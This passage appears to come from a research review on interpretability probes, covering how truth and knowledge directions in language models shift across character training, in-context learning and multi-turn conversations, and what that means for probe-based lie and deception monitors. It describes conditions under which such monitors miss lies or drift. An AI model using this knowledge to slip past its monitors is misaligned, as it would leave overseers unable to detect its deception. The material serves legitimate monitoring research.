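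A more intensive method, Open Character Training, did change the truth direction substantially. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after simpler fine-tuning. A newly trained probe gave lower scores to modern truths that people in the character's era would have rejected, but the original probe did not detect this change. The model's behaviour supported the new probe's result, as the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

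Even when a probe fails in a new context, another direction may work in both. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements. These probes were close to chance at detecting answers that a model had changed to please the user, but a single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them. The same may be possible for conversations, if the training data includes enough of them. However, steering along the general direction slightly reduced the models' performance, while more specific directions worked better, so a direction that can be read in every context may not be the one the model relies on.

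### Giving old words new neighbours

Context can also rearrange the representations of individual words. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid. They generated text by walking randomly between neighbouring squares and writing down the word at each step. Llama-3.1-8B received only this sequence and had to predict a word that could come next.

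The researchers averaged each word's recent hidden states and projected the averages onto the two directions along which they varied most. With enough context, the words formed a grid. To measure this without relying on a plot, they used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved rapidly.

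A model can keep the old arrangement alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two strongest directions still showed the usual weekly cycle, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. A probe that reads only the strongest directions could miss the order the model learned from the prompt.

Park and colleagues suggested that the model reorganises its representations to perform the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" when "apple" appears again. It can do this with two types of attention head: previous-token heads, which copy information about the previous token, and induction heads, which look up what followed the same word before. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced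 accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Disabling 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

The previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so copying information from it moves the vectors of neighbouring words closer together. In a simulation, adding to each random vector the average of its neighbours produced a clear grid. This suggests that the geometry is a by-product of the lookup, but it does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear when previous-token heads are active from the start.

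The grid is also hard for models to use later in the text. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The models reliably continued a walk directly, but struggled to continue it in their reply when the walk was in the user's message. The hidden states during the walk were about equally well organised in both cases.

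In another task, the models had to learn a rule from examples, such as moving two squares down the grid. They reached about 40% accuracy on the 4×4 grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. When the words appeared again in the examples, their hidden states reflected the grid less accurately than during the walk. A word's grid position can therefore be readable from its hidden state at one point in a text but much less so a few lines later.

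### Features that change over time

Many researchers look for directions without choosing labels in advance, using sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the usual training method ignores how language develops over time. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lVert x_t - Dz_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\Big]$$

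where $x_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, each column of $D$ is one feature's direction, and $z_t$ gives the strength of each feature. The penalty $R$ favours using only a few. In statistical terms, minimising this sum means finding the most probable features under the assumption

$$P(z_1,\ldots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

This is a product of identical terms, one for each token. It therefore implies that features at different tokens are independent, and that the thousandth token has about as many features as the tenth.

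Real hidden states do not behave this way. Lubana and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, earlier hidden states could account for up to 80% of the variance at a token, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states grew with position. But *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that the effective number of dimensions fell as a model processed longer walks on a 6×6 grid. A fixed number of features per token fits neither case well.

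Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into two parts:

$$x_t \approx Dz_{p,t} + Dz_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part, $z_{p,t}$, from earlier hidden states, weighted by their relevance to the current one. A sparse autoencoder then encodes what remains as the new part, $z_{n,t}$. Only the new part has to be sparse, so the predictable part can include many features that persist from token to token.

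On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed hidden states about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it grouped the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary autoencoder features followed the misleading one. It also separated the user's words from the assistant's in conversations and recovered the grid from random walks. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of nine words.

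Some of this smoothness comes from the method itself, because a combination of earlier hidden states tends to change slowly. Only the small grid experiment provides evidence that the model uses the predictable part. Both parts use the same fixed dictionary $D$ at every token. The method can separate lasting information from new information, but it has no built-in way to detect when a direction changes meaning during a conversation.

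### One probe for a whole conversation

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of probes across turns in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained probes on single questions to detect whether a model had enough information to answer, then tested the probes on 423 conversations in which the user revealed one requirement per turn. At some point the request becomes answerable, and the probe should detect this change.

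In the middle and later layers, where the probes had worked best on single questions, their AUC on the conversations was only 0.20–0.55 in three of four models. An AUC below 0.5 means they tended to rank complete requests as less complete than incomplete ones. New probes trained on the conversations scored 0.925–0.935. The original probes also classified the request as complete too early in 74–98% of conversations, usually by one or two turns.

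The old probe fails and a new one works, as in the second row of the key example, but the new probe may have learned different clues. The turn's position relative to the length of the conversation gave an AUC of 0.934 by itself. Among requests at the same turn, a classifier using the user's words did about as well as the probe. In one model, removing the model's own replies from the context improved the old probe, so those replies explain part of the change.

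Kamiński and colleagues found angles of 57–81° between the conversation direction and the space spanned by the single-question directions. Such angles can be misleading, because two directions may differ mainly in components that hardly vary in the data. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the test data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

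For example, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first component has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.001, the weighted cosine is 0.95, because the two probes give nearly the same scores. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

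*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained 243 probes at the end of a puzzle's clues and applied them unchanged at later positions as the model solved it. Their exact-match accuracy fell steadily towards zero, although probes trained in layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly between those layers. A shift in the probes' scores can also reduce exact-match accuracy without any change in the readout direction, so it should be compared with AUC. The same comparison would help explain why the login probe drifted towards "locked" after uneventful turns.

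Probes trained on short contexts can still work on longer ones. For Google's Gemini models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a test error of 2.38% for a probe trained on long contexts, which took 22 times the usual training resources. A probe designed with AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, had an error of 2.53% after training only on short contexts. This is encouraging for monitors that have to search long inputs, but a long input does not necessarily make the model take on a new role.

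When the readout direction changes during a conversation, developers can train the probe on several turns and roles, then test it on conversations it has not seen. They also have to decide whether the probe should track the beliefs of the default assistant or those of the role the model is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as the default assistant, even when it fits the current role. A probe that adapts to the role would fail to flag such a statement.

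Developers might also check the monitor during a conversation by inserting questions with known answers. General facts would be a poor choice because, in the chakra conversation, the probe still separated true from false answers about science while reversing the two on the subject under discussion.
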